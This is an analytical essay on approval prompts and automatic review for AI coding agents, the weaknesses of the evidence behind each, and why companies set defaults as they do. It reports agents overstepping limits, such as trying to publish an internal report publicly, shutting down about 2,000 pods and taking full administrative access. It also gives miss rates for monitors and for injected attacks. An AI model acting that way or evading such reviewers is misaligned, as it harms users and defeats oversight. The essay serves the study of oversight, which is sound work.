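People approve unsafe actions partly because of what approval prompts show them. Hossain and colleagues compared four prompt designs. Unsafe approvals fell from 55% with an ordinary prompt to 32.5% when people could also see the exact details of the action, the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps. They fell to 24.2% when the prompt organised the same facts around the action's consequence, although this further drop could be due to chance.

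The median decision also took longer with the best design, at 33 seconds compared with 16 for the ordinary prompt, and people approved slightly fewer of the legitimate requests. Half a minute is reasonable before an agent sends a client's records to someone, but few people would spend that long on each of a hundred routine commands.

A natural remedy for fatigue is to have software approve routine actions and ask people only about risky ones. In one group of Yan's experiment, a model approved eight actions itself and sent the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. These participants blocked 53.9% of the overreach, slightly less than participants who reviewed every action, but the groups were too small for that difference to mean much. They approved the rest, even though the model had sent them every case. If the model had refused all ten actions, it would have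 stopped all the overreach, but also three actions the user needed.

The session took about 11 minutes, so nobody had much time to get tired. Over a working week, cutting the number of prompts might help more.

Participants in another of Yan's groups wrote standing rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule could be set to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140. They then blocked only about 40% of the overreach. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, 133 had a participant's approval. People may sincerely want an agent to ask first and still say yes when it does.

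Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the design of current agents makes oversight difficult, and that long use of automation erodes the skills an overseer needs. They want developers to give overseers as much attention as they give the agents' abilities. This is a position paper that doesn't test its claims, but it is a fair objection to treating poor approvals as proof that people can't review agents. Hossain and colleagues' participants got much better at reviewing them once they had the relevant facts.

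### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use of Claude Code. It had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Each session got two scores from 0 to 10, one for how severe the harm was and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

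Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap appeared at every level of severity tested.

This evidence comes from real work, but it's much weaker than the experiment because the percentages are shares of flagged sessions and so depend on what the safety systems flag. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, including 63 that cause serious harm. If the systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes are equally dangerous. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the number of serious cases per 100,000 sessions in each mode.

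Users also chose their own mode, because auto mode wasn't yet the default. Those who chose auto mode may have been more careful or had safer tasks. Or they may have given the agent longer and riskier jobs, which would make auto mode look worse than it is.

Some of these "manual approval" sessions were also only partly manual. Many users had standing rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules. Part of the gap could therefore come from commands that nobody saw, rather than commands that somebody approved without reading.

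The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share their data for training and analysis. A bank or hospital has good reason to refuse, so the comparison probably includes few of the customers that an agent's mistake would hurt most.

Comparing incident rates for automatically approved code changes and other changes can be misleading. *RADAR at Meta* (2026), a blog post about Meta's automatic approval system, reports that the changes the system approved caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes. But the system approves only changes it classes as low-risk, so they should have caused fewer incidents whoever reviewed them.

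### What automatic review misses

Auto mode had a low rate of false alarms, but it did less well at catching agents' real mistakes. In March, Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases of agents overreaching, and it missed about nine (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The 11% miss rate in the August experiment falls within that range, so it doesn't show that auto mode had improved.

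Anthropic found some of the 52 cases because an employee had refused the action, so at least some people read their approval prompts. The company said that switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression" for those people. It also said auto mode couldn't simply replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study from outside Anthropic, reports the harshest result. It tested auto mode in April on tasks where the user's aim was clear but the instructions left the exact target or the level of risk open. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far. The researchers chose these tasks to be difficult and say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the two tests used different kinds of work. Anthropic has strengthened auto mode since then. Nobody had people review the same actions, so we don't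 know whether they would have done better, although users at least know which target they meant.

OpenAI's reviewer performed similarly in the company's own tests, refusing 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went too far, according to Trębacz and colleagues. They warn against treating it as a guarantee of security.

Automatic review may matter less against prompt injection, at least with the newest models. Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to attack several agents with hidden instructions. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But Anthropic reports that only 0.09% succeeded in bypass mode, so the models resisted nearly all of the attacks on their own. Automatic review made a bigger difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reducing the share of attacks that succeeded from 19% to just under 6%. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly afterwards,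 which could change that result.

These attacks weren't compared against human reviewers either. Simon Willison accepts that constant approvals don't keep people safe, but he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm, because that protection doesn't depend on anyone spotting a bad action in time.

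Nobody seems to have independently repeated the 1,053-tester experiment. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, because agents that stop less often can do more work. It also didn't say how many different dangerous commands it used. If there were only a few, the 89% could change a lot with a different set of commands. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is wide enough that auto mode would probably still do better than a distracted user, but the exact size of its advantage is uncertain.

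### Hobbyists

Automatic review is very likely safer than manual approval for hobbyists who approve prompts without reading them. It also interrupts them less.

By the experiment's measure, careless approvals stop about one dangerous command in seven, and automatic review stops almost nine in ten. Someone who switches to bypass mode loses that protection. A hobbyist on an isolated machine with nothing valuable on it may not mind, but many people use these agents on their own files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files. Automatic approval of the agent's actions was a contributing factor in 80 of them, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information. People rarely report sessions that go well, so these counts can't show how risky bypass mode is, but they do show that it has contributed to real accidents.

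Approvals may be more useful for ordinary consumers. Participants in Yan's experiment, none of whom worked in software, refused an unrequested $25 airport lounge pass about two-thirds of the time when they had to approve every action. A price and a description are easier to judge than a line of code, and a personal agent shouldn't need to buy things every few minutes. Meta and OpenAI therefore have good reason to keep approvals for purchases even if they drop most others.

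### Developers

Most developers would probably be safer with automatic review for everyday coding, even those who think of themselves as careful. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference could easily be chance.

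Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for how much each person used agents. The answers are self-reported, though few people would exaggerate their carelessness, and the sample doesn't represent all developers.

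A developer would have to stop about 83% of an agent's overreach to match auto mode's result on the 52 real cases. No group in these experiments reached that rate. The best, Hossain and colleagues' group with the redesigned prompt, refused about 76% of unsafe requests. The tasks were different, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest how attentive a developer would need to be.

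The exception is work on live systems with loosely worded instructions, where Ji and colleagues found that auto mode missed most of the overreach. For that work, a developer should either specify what the agent may touch or keep approving its actions. Reviewing the plan and the finished code is worthwhile in any mode, because automatic review looks for dangerous actions and can approve a safe command that builds the wrong thing.

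### Regulated firms

The evidence applies least to regulated firms, because Anthropic compared auto mode with a typical user. A bank may require someone who didn't write a change to a live system to review it before a scheduled release. That person reviews a few changes a day and is accountable for mistakes. Nobody has measured how often such a reviewer catches an agent's harmful action, and the 13.6% figure would be a poor estimate.

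A firm shouldn't assume that its reviewers are good at this, though. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported more approvals without close review than other developers for six of the seven types of action.

Expertise doesn't guarantee independent judgment either. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 professional analysts work through a realistic problem with an AI agent. For each of four decisions, a coin flip determined which of two reasonable options the agent would favour. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. The analysts weren't making mistakes, since both options were reasonable. But a second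 reviewer who relies on the agent's explanation of a change may provide less of a check than the firm thinks.

Apart from any approvals the law requires, a firm would do well to review every action automatically and add a human reviewer for the few kinds of action that could be very costly. The inattentive testers stopped only 6 of the 1,053 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed. With the same invented costs as before, even their review would be worth 25 cents when a harmful action would cost the firm more than about $440,000. A trained reviewer who sees only a few requests a day should be worth adding when much less is at stake.

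This fits Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes production changes by hand. It also makes records more important, because nobody will have seen most of what the agent did. Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

A bank could test its own approvals by adapting Anthropic's experiment. It could occasionally show its reviewers a request that looks dangerous but does nothing if approved, much as companies send staff fake phishing emails. If the reviewers caught most of these requests, the bank would have good reason to keep manual approval. If they caught one in seven, it would need to change how they review or stop counting their approval as protection.

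## Which customers do the defaults follow?

If automatic review stops more dangerous commands than a distracted person does, a company could make it the default simply because it is safer. That was a large part of Anthropic's case for the August change, but safety alone doesn't explain why freelance programmers got the new default before banks did, or why OpenAI turned dots on for large companies within weeks of launching them.

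Other influences on the defaults could be the customers who pay the most, existing users' habits, pressure from rivals, the companies' own engineers, and the models' training data.

### Do the biggest spenders get their way?

If defaults follow revenue and enterprises want caution, the company that depends more on enterprises should have the more cautious defaults.

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion and OpenAI's was about $10 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). The totals aren't quite comparable, because Anthropic includes sales through its cloud partners and OpenAI counts only its share of some partner sales.

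Neither company seems to have published a split between consumers, developers and enterprises. Anthropic's stock market filing comes closest. According to *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra, usage-based payments made up 79% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions made up the other 21%. These figures don't separate businesses from individuals, since a hobbyist who uses the API pays by usage and a company's Team seats are subscriptions.

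Just over 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 each in the year to September, and together they supplied 74% of Anthropic's revenue. About 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. Some 250 customers spent more than $10 million each (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). PitchBook (2026), which analyses private companies, put the enterprise share of revenue at 80% in June.

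OpenAI started the year with about 60% of its revenue from consumers and 40% from enterprises, according to IT之家's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026), which cites CNBC. On 4 November, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that most revenue now came from enterprise sales (凤凰网, *OpenAI总裁称公司大部分收入来自企业销售，预计2027年做好上市准备*, 2026). Six days later, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the split was even (杨, *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*, 2026).

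Friar also said enterprise revenue had doubled from the previous quarter, while consumer revenue had grown by 20%. Total revenue rose from $6.7 billion to $10 billion, so those growth rates imply about $4.9 billion from enterprises and $5.1 billion from consumers, which supports Friar's split for the quarter as a whole. Brockman may have been referring to more recent months.

Anthropic is therefore the company that depends more on enterprises, but its defaults aren't consistently the more cautious ones.

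| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise share of revenue | About 80% | About 50% |
| How the coding agent starts for individuals | Automatic review | Sandbox, with approvals for going outside it |
| How the coding agent starts for Enterprise | Approvals | Sandbox, with approvals for going outside it |
| Agent that works in the cloud, for Enterprise | Off until an owner enables it | On, once a member creates a dot |

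Anthropic is more careful about cloud agents for Enterprise customers, as the revenue explanation predicts. But for individual programmers, it is Codex that stops to ask a person.

Two companies are too few to test the idea properly, since they differ in many other ways. OpenAI's own history is somewhat more useful. The enterprise share of its revenue rose from about 40% to about half during 2026, and over the same months it began turning new agents on for Enterprise customers who hadn't opted out. If more enterprise revenue led to more cautious defaults, OpenAI's defaults should have become more cautious over that period.

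Enterprises may have been paying for autonomy. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes OpenAI's recovery partly to a greater focus on agents that automate customers' work, along with new models and steep price cuts.

#### Who pays when an agent runs all night?

Anthropic has a financial reason to want more autonomy, especially for enterprises, because usage-based billing charges for tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. At Sacra's listed prices for Claude Opus 5.5, an overnight task that reads 5 million tokens and writes 1 million adds $40 to Anthropic's revenue, before any discounts, on an Enterprise plan that bills for usage. On a $200-a-month Max plan, the same task adds no revenue unless the subscriber exceeds the plan's allowance, and Anthropic still pays for the computing.

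Anthropic loosened the default first on individual and Team plans, where much of the extra work earns it nothing directly. So a company that only wanted to sell more tokens would have started with Enterprise.

The risk of losing customers explains that order better. Anthropic's average large customer spent about $2.2 million in the year to September, and its average smaller customer spent about $230. Losing one large customer would cost as much as losing roughly 9,500 smaller ones, so it makes sense to try a new default on smaller customers first.

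Large customers do switch model providers. Sacra describes how Spellbook, a contract-review company, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic released a competing legal product. But Spellbook moved that spending because of the competition, and a customer that dislikes a default can usually change it without switching providers.

Many of Anthropic's biggest customers may not care about these defaults. Companies that build their own products on Anthropic's models decide when those products ask for approval, so Claude Code's starting mode makes no difference to their customers. The share of revenue from large customers therefore probably overstates how much revenue depends on Anthropic's choice of default.

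### Following the crowd

If defaults follow usage, a company should change a default once most users have already switched away from it. OpenAI's change to its health data default fits this pattern closely, because most users of the feature had already chosen not to be asked each time.

When Anthropic changed Claude Code, it also cited its users' habits, such as approving nearly every prompt and writing broad standing rules. Prompts mostly waste time if users are going to approve them anyway.

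But auto mode departs from those habits by setting aside people's broad rules. It also refuses some actions that a user explicitly requests. Anthropic describes the mode as a balance between people's wish not to be interrupted and the need to avoid harmful actions. So the company seems to have treated the habits partly as a preference and partly as a fault in the old design.

The habits also came from the old default. People write these rules to silence prompts, so if Claude Code had asked less often from the start, fewer people might have written rules that allow every Python command. Anthropic can't infer what users want from how they cope with a setting it chose.

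It's not clear that most users share these habits. Anthropic reported that a quarter of interactive sessions began in bypass mode, but that figure counts sessions rather than people. If one developer in a group of ten runs 30 sessions a week in bypass mode and the other nine run ten each with approvals, bypass mode accounts for 25% of sessions but only 10% of developers. A company that goes by sessions will give the most weight to its heaviest users, who are also the most likely to skip approvals.

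Usage is the weakest explanation for which plans got the new default first. Anthropic's published figures don't compare Enterprise developers with individuals, so they give no evidence that Enterprise developers read their prompts more carefully. If habits were the whole reason, Enterprise should have changed on the same day as the other plans. Anthropic says it delayed the Enterprise change so that administrators could review it, which concerns who controls the agent rather than how people use it.

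### Did OpenClaw force everyone's hand?

In March 2026, a few weeks after OpenClaw became popular, several companies announced products with a similar appeal. Nvidia presented NemoClaw, a set of services meant to make OpenClaw more reliable and secure. Perplexity announced a business version of its Computer agent. Anthropic released Dispatch, which lets someone start a Cowork task from a phone while the agent works on their computer at home or in the office. Snowflake, a data company, released Project SnowWork, an agent for office tasks.

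Enthusiasts liked OpenClaw largely for its freedom, but rival companies copied its range of functions and advertised tighter limits, which suggests that enthusiasts did not set the direction. One marketer quoted by Axios called Dispatch "OpenClaw for grown-ups" and estimated that it offered 90% of the function far more securely. The Information linked the safer versions to OpenClaw's embarrassing security failures, including the deletion of Summer Yue's email.

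Axios reported that excitement about OpenClaw had prompted these announcements, but the evidence for that differs from product to product.

It's strongest for NemoClaw, because NemoClaw secures OpenClaw and couldn't exist without it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also said publicly that every company needed an OpenClaw strategy.

Perplexity marketed itself as the more secure alternative to OpenClaw. But the business version extended Perplexity's existing agent system, so OpenClaw may have affected the advertising and release date more than the product.

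The case for Dispatch is the weakest. Anthropic released Cowork in January, and the attention it received sent more people to OpenClaw, which had come out earlier and helped to popularise Cowork in turn. Starting work from a phone is also an obvious next feature for any agent that takes an hour to finish a task, and Anthropic might well have built it anyway.

Dispatch changed where a person could start a task, but it didn't introduce automatic review either. Anthropic released auto mode for Claude Code in the same month, but explained it by the number of prompts programmers were clicking through, a problem that existed before OpenClaw. The dates alone therefore don't show that OpenClaw prompted either release.

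Internal plans would show how much OpenClaw influenced Dispatch. It had little influence if Anthropic had scheduled Dispatch for March before OpenClaw took off, but a real one if engineers dropped other work in February to build it. For now, it's reasonable to think that OpenClaw convinced companies that people wanted a general-purpose personal agent, and made some of them hurry. There's much less reason to think that it loosened the defaults, since Muse and dots, which came out six months later, still ask before they spend the user's money.

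### Engineers who use their own product

Anthropic's staff use auto mode by default for all their work in Claude Code. If companies build agents around their own engineers' preferences, we would expect new defaults to reach coding tools first and to guard best against the accidents engineers fear. Claude Code did get the new default about two and a half months before Cowork.

The staff also supplied many of the cases in Anthropic's March tests of auto mode. Anthropic has since described three more actions that auto mode stopped inside the company:

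- When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
- During a long session, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods, the units in which a cluster of computers runs software. It had also queued deletions that would have torn down hundreds of the chips that were training models.
- An employee asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude reached for a role with full administrative control of the account.

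An accident like the second could cost many times what most hobbyists' computers are worth. Anthropic's engineers may share hobbyists' enthusiasm for agents, but like an enterprise's developers, they work on shared systems that their employer depends on. Instead of bypass mode, Anthropic gave them a check that can block an action. A default that suits Anthropic's staff could therefore suit a large software company quite well. It might suit a hospital's billing office less, because the people who tested it worked mostly with code.

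OpenAI's practice counts against the explanation that defaults follow staff preferences. Its engineers also work with an automatic reviewer, but Codex still prompts customers for approval by default. A company can evidently prefer a different arrangement for its customers than for its own engineers.

It's also unclear how far Anthropic's engineers chose auto mode themselves. An employer that sets a default for its staff is acting as an administrator, much as Garner Health did, and companies commonly test products on their employees before selling them.

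Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also shaped auto mode. It spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of those that got through. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more context, such as whether a code repository was public. Auto mode's miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks, including a set Anthropic never saw, fell from 12% to 7%. So the staff seem to have influenced what auto mode looks for more than who gets it by default.

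### Whose conversations train the models?

Anthropic and OpenAI have usually kept business customers' data out of training unless the customer agrees. Under the terms Anthropic introduced in 2025, people on its free, Pro and Max plans could decide whether it trained on their conversations. Those terms didn't cover Team, Enterprise or API customers. At that time, OpenAI could train on individuals' conversations unless they opted out, and it excluded business and API data by default. Either company may have changed its terms since.

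Individuals could therefore have more influence than enterprises on how a model behaves. Suppose a company trained a model on thousands of sessions in which hobbyists were pleased when the agent finished without asking anything. The resulting model might ask everyone fewer questions, including employees at a bank. The bank's administrator could require approvals for certain actions but couldn't easily restore the model's habit of stopping to check what someone meant.

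This is possible, but the terms only specify which data a company may use, not how much of it ends up in training or whether it makes the model stop to ask more or less often. Complaints from individuals whose photographs an agent deleted could just as well make the next model more careful. A company could test this by training two versions of a model, one with individuals' sessions and one without, and comparing how often each stops to ask. Neither company appears to have published such a test.

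The explanation also accounts poorly for defaults, which people at the company choose and the model doesn't learn. Team customers got auto mode by default on the same day as individuals. If access to training data decided who got autonomy first, Anthropic should have treated Team customers like Enterprise customers, because its 2025 terms excluded both from training.

Data may have a more modest influence, as part of the evidence a company has when it sets the defaults. Accounts that refused to share their data had no effect on Anthropic's comparison of harm in real sessions, however much they stood to lose.

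### What enterprises have changed

Cowork's general release in April 2026 shows enterprises' influence most clearly. According to Anthropic, companies that had seen one team benefit from the agent often wanted to offer it to more staff. That raised questions about who should get access, how to manage the cost and how to see what each team was doing.

The release addressed each of these. Administrators on the Enterprise plan could sort staff into groups and turn Cowork on for only some groups, set a budget for each team, and see who was using the agent. They could also send their security tools a fuller log, which included the files the agent read or changed.

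Anthropic had a promotional reason to present the features as a response to customers. But it's hard to see who else would have wanted them, since a hobbyist has no other users to organize into groups and no security department to review the logs.

None of the features in that announcement made new tasks require more approvals by default. Some had nothing to do with safety. Budgets, for example, are meant to control costs, though they also limit how much work a team's agents can do on their own.

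The early users weren't taking very large risks. Most of Cowork's use came from outside engineering, and departments such as finance and legal mainly gave it supporting work, such as project updates and presentations, rather than their most important tasks. At Jamf, a software company, it turned a seven-part performance review into a 45-minute guided self-assessment. Somebody will probably notice a mistake in a draft like that before it does much harm. A way to decide who got the agent was more useful to these companies than an approval prompt before every step.

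OpenAI has responded to similar demands. Early in 2026 it launched Frontier, a platform on which large companies build and manage their own agents. Each agent has its own identity, explicit permissions and limits designed for regulated work, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches platform to manage AI agents*. It made sense for OpenAI to sell companies these controls, because rivals were winning business customers. In April Anthropic passed OpenAI in the number of business customers for the first time, according to data from the payments company Ramp cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026).

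OpenAI sold Frontier on ease of adoption as well as caution. Its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, said companies lacked a simple way to let agents work as teammates without rebuilding everything around them. Frontier's controls make it easier for a company to give agents more work.

#### Does auto mode make companies more productive?

Some enterprises have pressed for autonomy more directly. Gusto and Garner Health, for example, adopted automatic review before Anthropic made it the default for any customer.

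The commercial case rests largely on one figure from Anthropic, which reports that people at its Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed sets of code changes). An executive could reasonably find that more persuasive than any argument about fatigue.

But the people using auto mode chose it, or their employers did. Developers who produce a lot of code face the most approval prompts, so they would probably switch first even if auto mode didn't increase their output. A team might also adopt it at the start of a big project, when output might rise anyway. Anthropic doesn't say whether it compared auto mode users with their colleagues or with their own earlier work, and both comparisons have weaknesses.

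Pull requests are also an imperfect measure. A developer who splits one large change into five small ones submits five pull requests instead of one without doing more work. Each may also need a colleague's review, so some of the time the developer saves on prompts could be time the colleague spends reviewing.

Anthropic could do much better with data it probably already has, because on 14 August the default changed for Team customers but not for Enterprise customers. If Team developers' output then rose by 20% while Enterprise developers' rose by 5%, the difference of 15 percentage points would be a fair first estimate of the change's effect. Anthropic would need to check that the two groups had been growing at similar rates before the change, and leave out teams whose administrators had already set a default. It could make the same comparison for code changes that developers later had to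 undo, to see whether the extra code was any good.

### Starting modes and controls

Usage explains Anthropic's choice of a starting mode for individuals better than revenue does. Programmers were approving almost everything, and many were removing the prompts altogether. Anthropic's own staff had also given it a replacement, already tried on valuable systems. Neither influence would have been enough alone, because programmers' habits could also have justified bypass mode, and Anthropic could have kept its staff's experience inside the company, as OpenAI largely has.

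Revenue better explains the delay on the Enterprise plan. A few thousand organisations supply most of Anthropic's income, and their administrators expect to review a change before it reaches their staff. Anthropic gave them time and a way to refuse, but did not promise that approvals would remain the default.

OpenAI fits this division less neatly. Codex starts with the same cautious settings for a hobbyist and a bank, so there's no sign that individuals have loosened them. Dots fit better because OpenAI was at first more cautious with Enterprise customers than with individuals, then reversed the Enterprise default. OpenAI gave enterprises control over who could have a dot, but most had no obvious say in whether the default changed.

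There is reasonable evidence that OpenClaw influenced which products companies built, but poor evidence that it influenced those products' default settings. Training data has the least support of the five as an explanation for defaults.

These judgements rely heavily on what Anthropic and OpenAI have published about their own decisions. A company is more likely to announce that it listened to its users than that it was worried about a large contract. Enterprises might therefore have more influence over the starting mode than they appear to, which could become clear if either company published the objections its biggest customers raised before a default changed and what it did about them.

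## Can product tiers keep caution and autonomy side by side?

Anthropic starts freelance programmers in automatic review and programmers at large companies with approvals. This seems to settle the disagreement between them, because each group gets roughly the setting it says it wants. It's less clear whether the arrangement will last or whether it's good for people on neither plan. Earlier economic research on companies that sell one product in several versions explains much of this.

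### Why companies sell versions

Shapiro and Varian (1998) describe a seller of information with 100 customers. Forty are impatient and would pay $100 for immediate access or $40 for delayed access. The other 60 are patient and would pay $50 for immediate access or $30 for delayed access. If the seller offers only immediate access, it earns the most by charging everyone $50, for a total of $5,000.

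With their numbers, the seller can raise revenue to $5,400 by offering both versions, at $90 for immediate delivery and $30 for late delivery. An impatient customer gains $10 from either one, so $90 is the most the seller can charge before these customers start buying the late version. However, the patient customers now wait for something the seller could have sent immediately.

Mussa and Rosen (1978), in *Monopoly and Product Quality*, worked out how much worse a monopolist should make the cheap version. Suppose n₁ buyers will each pay θ₁ for an extra unit of quality, and n₂ keener buyers will pay a higher amount, θ₂. If it's worth selling a cheap version at all, its most profitable quality satisfies

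n₁ × (θ₁ − cost of one more unit) = n₂ × (θ₂ − θ₁)

The left side is the profit the seller loses on the less keen buyers by making the cheap version slightly worse. The right side is the extra money it can charge the keener buyers, who now find the cheap version less tempting.

Suppose 70 buyers value each unit of quality at $4 and 30 value it at $6, and the cost in dollars of one more unit equals the quality already reached, so it is $4 at a quality of 4. The less keen buyers would get a quality of 4 in a competitive market, but only about 3.1 from a monopolist. With 30 less keen buyers and 70 keener ones, the formula would give a negative quality, so the monopolist would drop the cheap version.

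Audit trails and administrator limits fit this theory well. They do customers no harm, and large firms will pay far more for them than individuals will. A seller therefore has a reason to leave them out of cheap plans even when including them would cost almost nothing. A small medical practice may go without records it would have liked because the seller is using them to persuade a hospital to buy the Enterprise plan. Competition between Anthropic and OpenAI limits how much either can leave out of its cheap plans.

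Autonomy doesn't fit Mussa and Rosen's model, in which all buyers agree on which version of a product is better. A hobbyist might pay to remove the approval steps that a bank would pay to add. Tiers should therefore separate these customers unusually well, without the seller having to make either version worse, provided each customer ends up on the right plan.

### People keep the default they get

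A product tier's starting mode matters mainly because some users don't choose their own. Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American company that changed the default for its retirement savings plan in April 1998. Employees previously had to sign up, but the company began enrolling new employees automatically unless they opted out.

Among employees who had been at the company for 3 to 15 months, 37% of those who had to sign up were saving, compared with 86% of those enrolled automatically. The default contribution was 3% of pay, and 76% of the automatically enrolled savers were still contributing exactly that, compared with 11% of savers who had signed up themselves.

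Madrian and Shea's figures also suggest that the default kept about 12% of the new employees at a 3% savings rate when they would otherwise have saved at a different rate. *For Better or For Worse*, by Choi, Laibson and colleagues, found that few employees at three large firms opted out of automatic enrolment.

Madrian and Shea attribute this partly to inertia and partly to employees treating the default as advice from their employer. An administrator could easily treat an AI company's default the same way, reasoning that if Anthropic starts most of its customers in auto mode, it presumably thinks auto mode is safe.

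The comparison with pensions is limited, because a pension contribution comes out of someone's pay without bothering them, while approval prompts can interrupt a programmer all day. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a standing rule to get rid of some prompts. They were much less likely to keep the cautious default than savers were to keep the 3% contribution.

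Users will probably keep a default with few approvals more often than one with many, because few approvals give them little reason to open the settings until something goes wrong. More users are therefore likely to move from approvals towards autonomy than the other way.

### One default or two?

Suppose 70% of a company's customers are individuals and 30% are enterprise users, and all of them keep the default they get. The table uses invented numbers to show how much each default is worth to them compared with full approvals.

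| Default | Value to an individual | Value to an enterprise user | Average per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full approvals for all | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle setting for all | +4 | −1 | 2.5 |
| Full autonomy for all | +6 | −10 | 1.2 |
| Two tiers: autonomy for individuals, approvals for enterprises | +6 | 0 | 4.2 |

The middle setting's average is 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 1 = 2.5. A company that earns more when its customers get more value will choose this setting if it can have only one default. With two tiers, it can give each group the setting it prefers, which raises the average to 4.2.

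Tiers therefore protect enterprise users from a default they mildly disliked. They also loosen the default for individuals, because enterprise users had kept it stricter. A small share of enterprise users is enough to do this, since with one default for everyone, the company prefers the middle setting to full autonomy whenever they make up more than about 18% of its customers.

A company might weight its customers by revenue instead of equally. If enterprises supplied 80% of revenue, roughly their share at Anthropic, the middle setting would average zero, and the company would have no reason to prefer it to full approvals. So the more a company depends on enterprises, the more cautious the default that individuals share with them, and the more caution individuals lose when the company introduces tiers.

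#### Counting everyone else

Suppose each individual's agent also does 1 unit of harm to outsiders at the middle setting and 4 at full autonomy, perhaps through spam or leaked messages. Enterprise agents do outsiders no harm. The middle setting is then worth 2.5 − 0.7 = 1.8 per customer, and the two tiers are worth 4.2 − 2.8 = 1.4. Every customer prefers the tiers and the company earns more from them, but society is worse off.

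This result depends heavily on the assumption that full autonomy does 4 units of harm to outsiders per individual. If the harm were less than about 3.4, tiers would still be better than the middle setting. Nobody has measured this harm for real agents. The assumption that enterprise agents harm no outsiders is also generous, since the bad advice from Meta's in-house agent exposed users' data to employees who shouldn't have seen it. If approvals prevent some of that harm, tiers look better than they do here, because they give enterprises more approvals than the middle setting would.

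Some cautious customers will also be on the wrong plan. Suppose that 5 of every 100 customers are small firms that share the individual tier but have as much to lose as an enterprise. Each of them loses 1 under the middle setting, but 10 under the individual tier's full autonomy unless they change it. The average outcome for all customers still rises from 2.25 to 3.4 when the company introduces tiers, so the company can't tell from its revenue that these firms are worse off.

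### What happens when the demanding customers leave

The economist Albert Hirschman described a similar loss of restraint in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Unhappy customers can leave or complain, and those who care most about quality may be the first to leave. When the most demanding parents move their children to private schools, the public schools lose the people most likely to press for improvements, and officials may even welcome having fewer complaints.

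When a company offers product tiers, its demanding customers switch to another version of the product instead of leaving. They still complain, but mostly about the version they use.

An opt-out can have the same effect without any tiers. In the example with one default for everyone, suppose enterprises can restore full approvals for themselves. If none do, the middle setting averages 2.5 and full autonomy averages 1.2. If half opt out of whichever default the company picks, the middle setting averages 2.65 and full autonomy 2.7, so the company now prefers full autonomy. The administrators who opt out protect their own staff, but they also remove the company's reason to be careful with everyone else. Enterprises that never got round to opting out go from −1 to −10.

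*Taking Voice Seriously*, an article about Hirschman's ideas, argues that leaders respond to unhappy members when leaving is easy or impossible, but less so in between. The argument is mainly about public services, so it applies only loosely to software, but it suggests that small firms may again be the ones ignored. A hobbyist can easily try another agent, and a big bank spends enough to be heard. A ten-person firm that has connected its files and customer database to an agent can't switch so easily, and its complaint is one among millions.

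Even with separate tiers, Anthropic has so far moved individuals to automatic review by default, which is closer to the middle setting than full autonomy is. One reason may be that Anthropic planned from the start to make auto mode the default for Enterprise too. If a company wants banks to accept the same default later, it has to make that default strict enough for them, so enterprises can influence a default before it applies to them.

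If that's right, a permanent split between the tiers could be worse for individuals than a temporary one, because the company would no longer need a default that both groups could accept.

### Every plan can share the same model

A tier can change when software stops an agent, but it has much less effect on what the agent tries to do. That depends largely on how the company trained the model, and companies often sell the same model on several plans.

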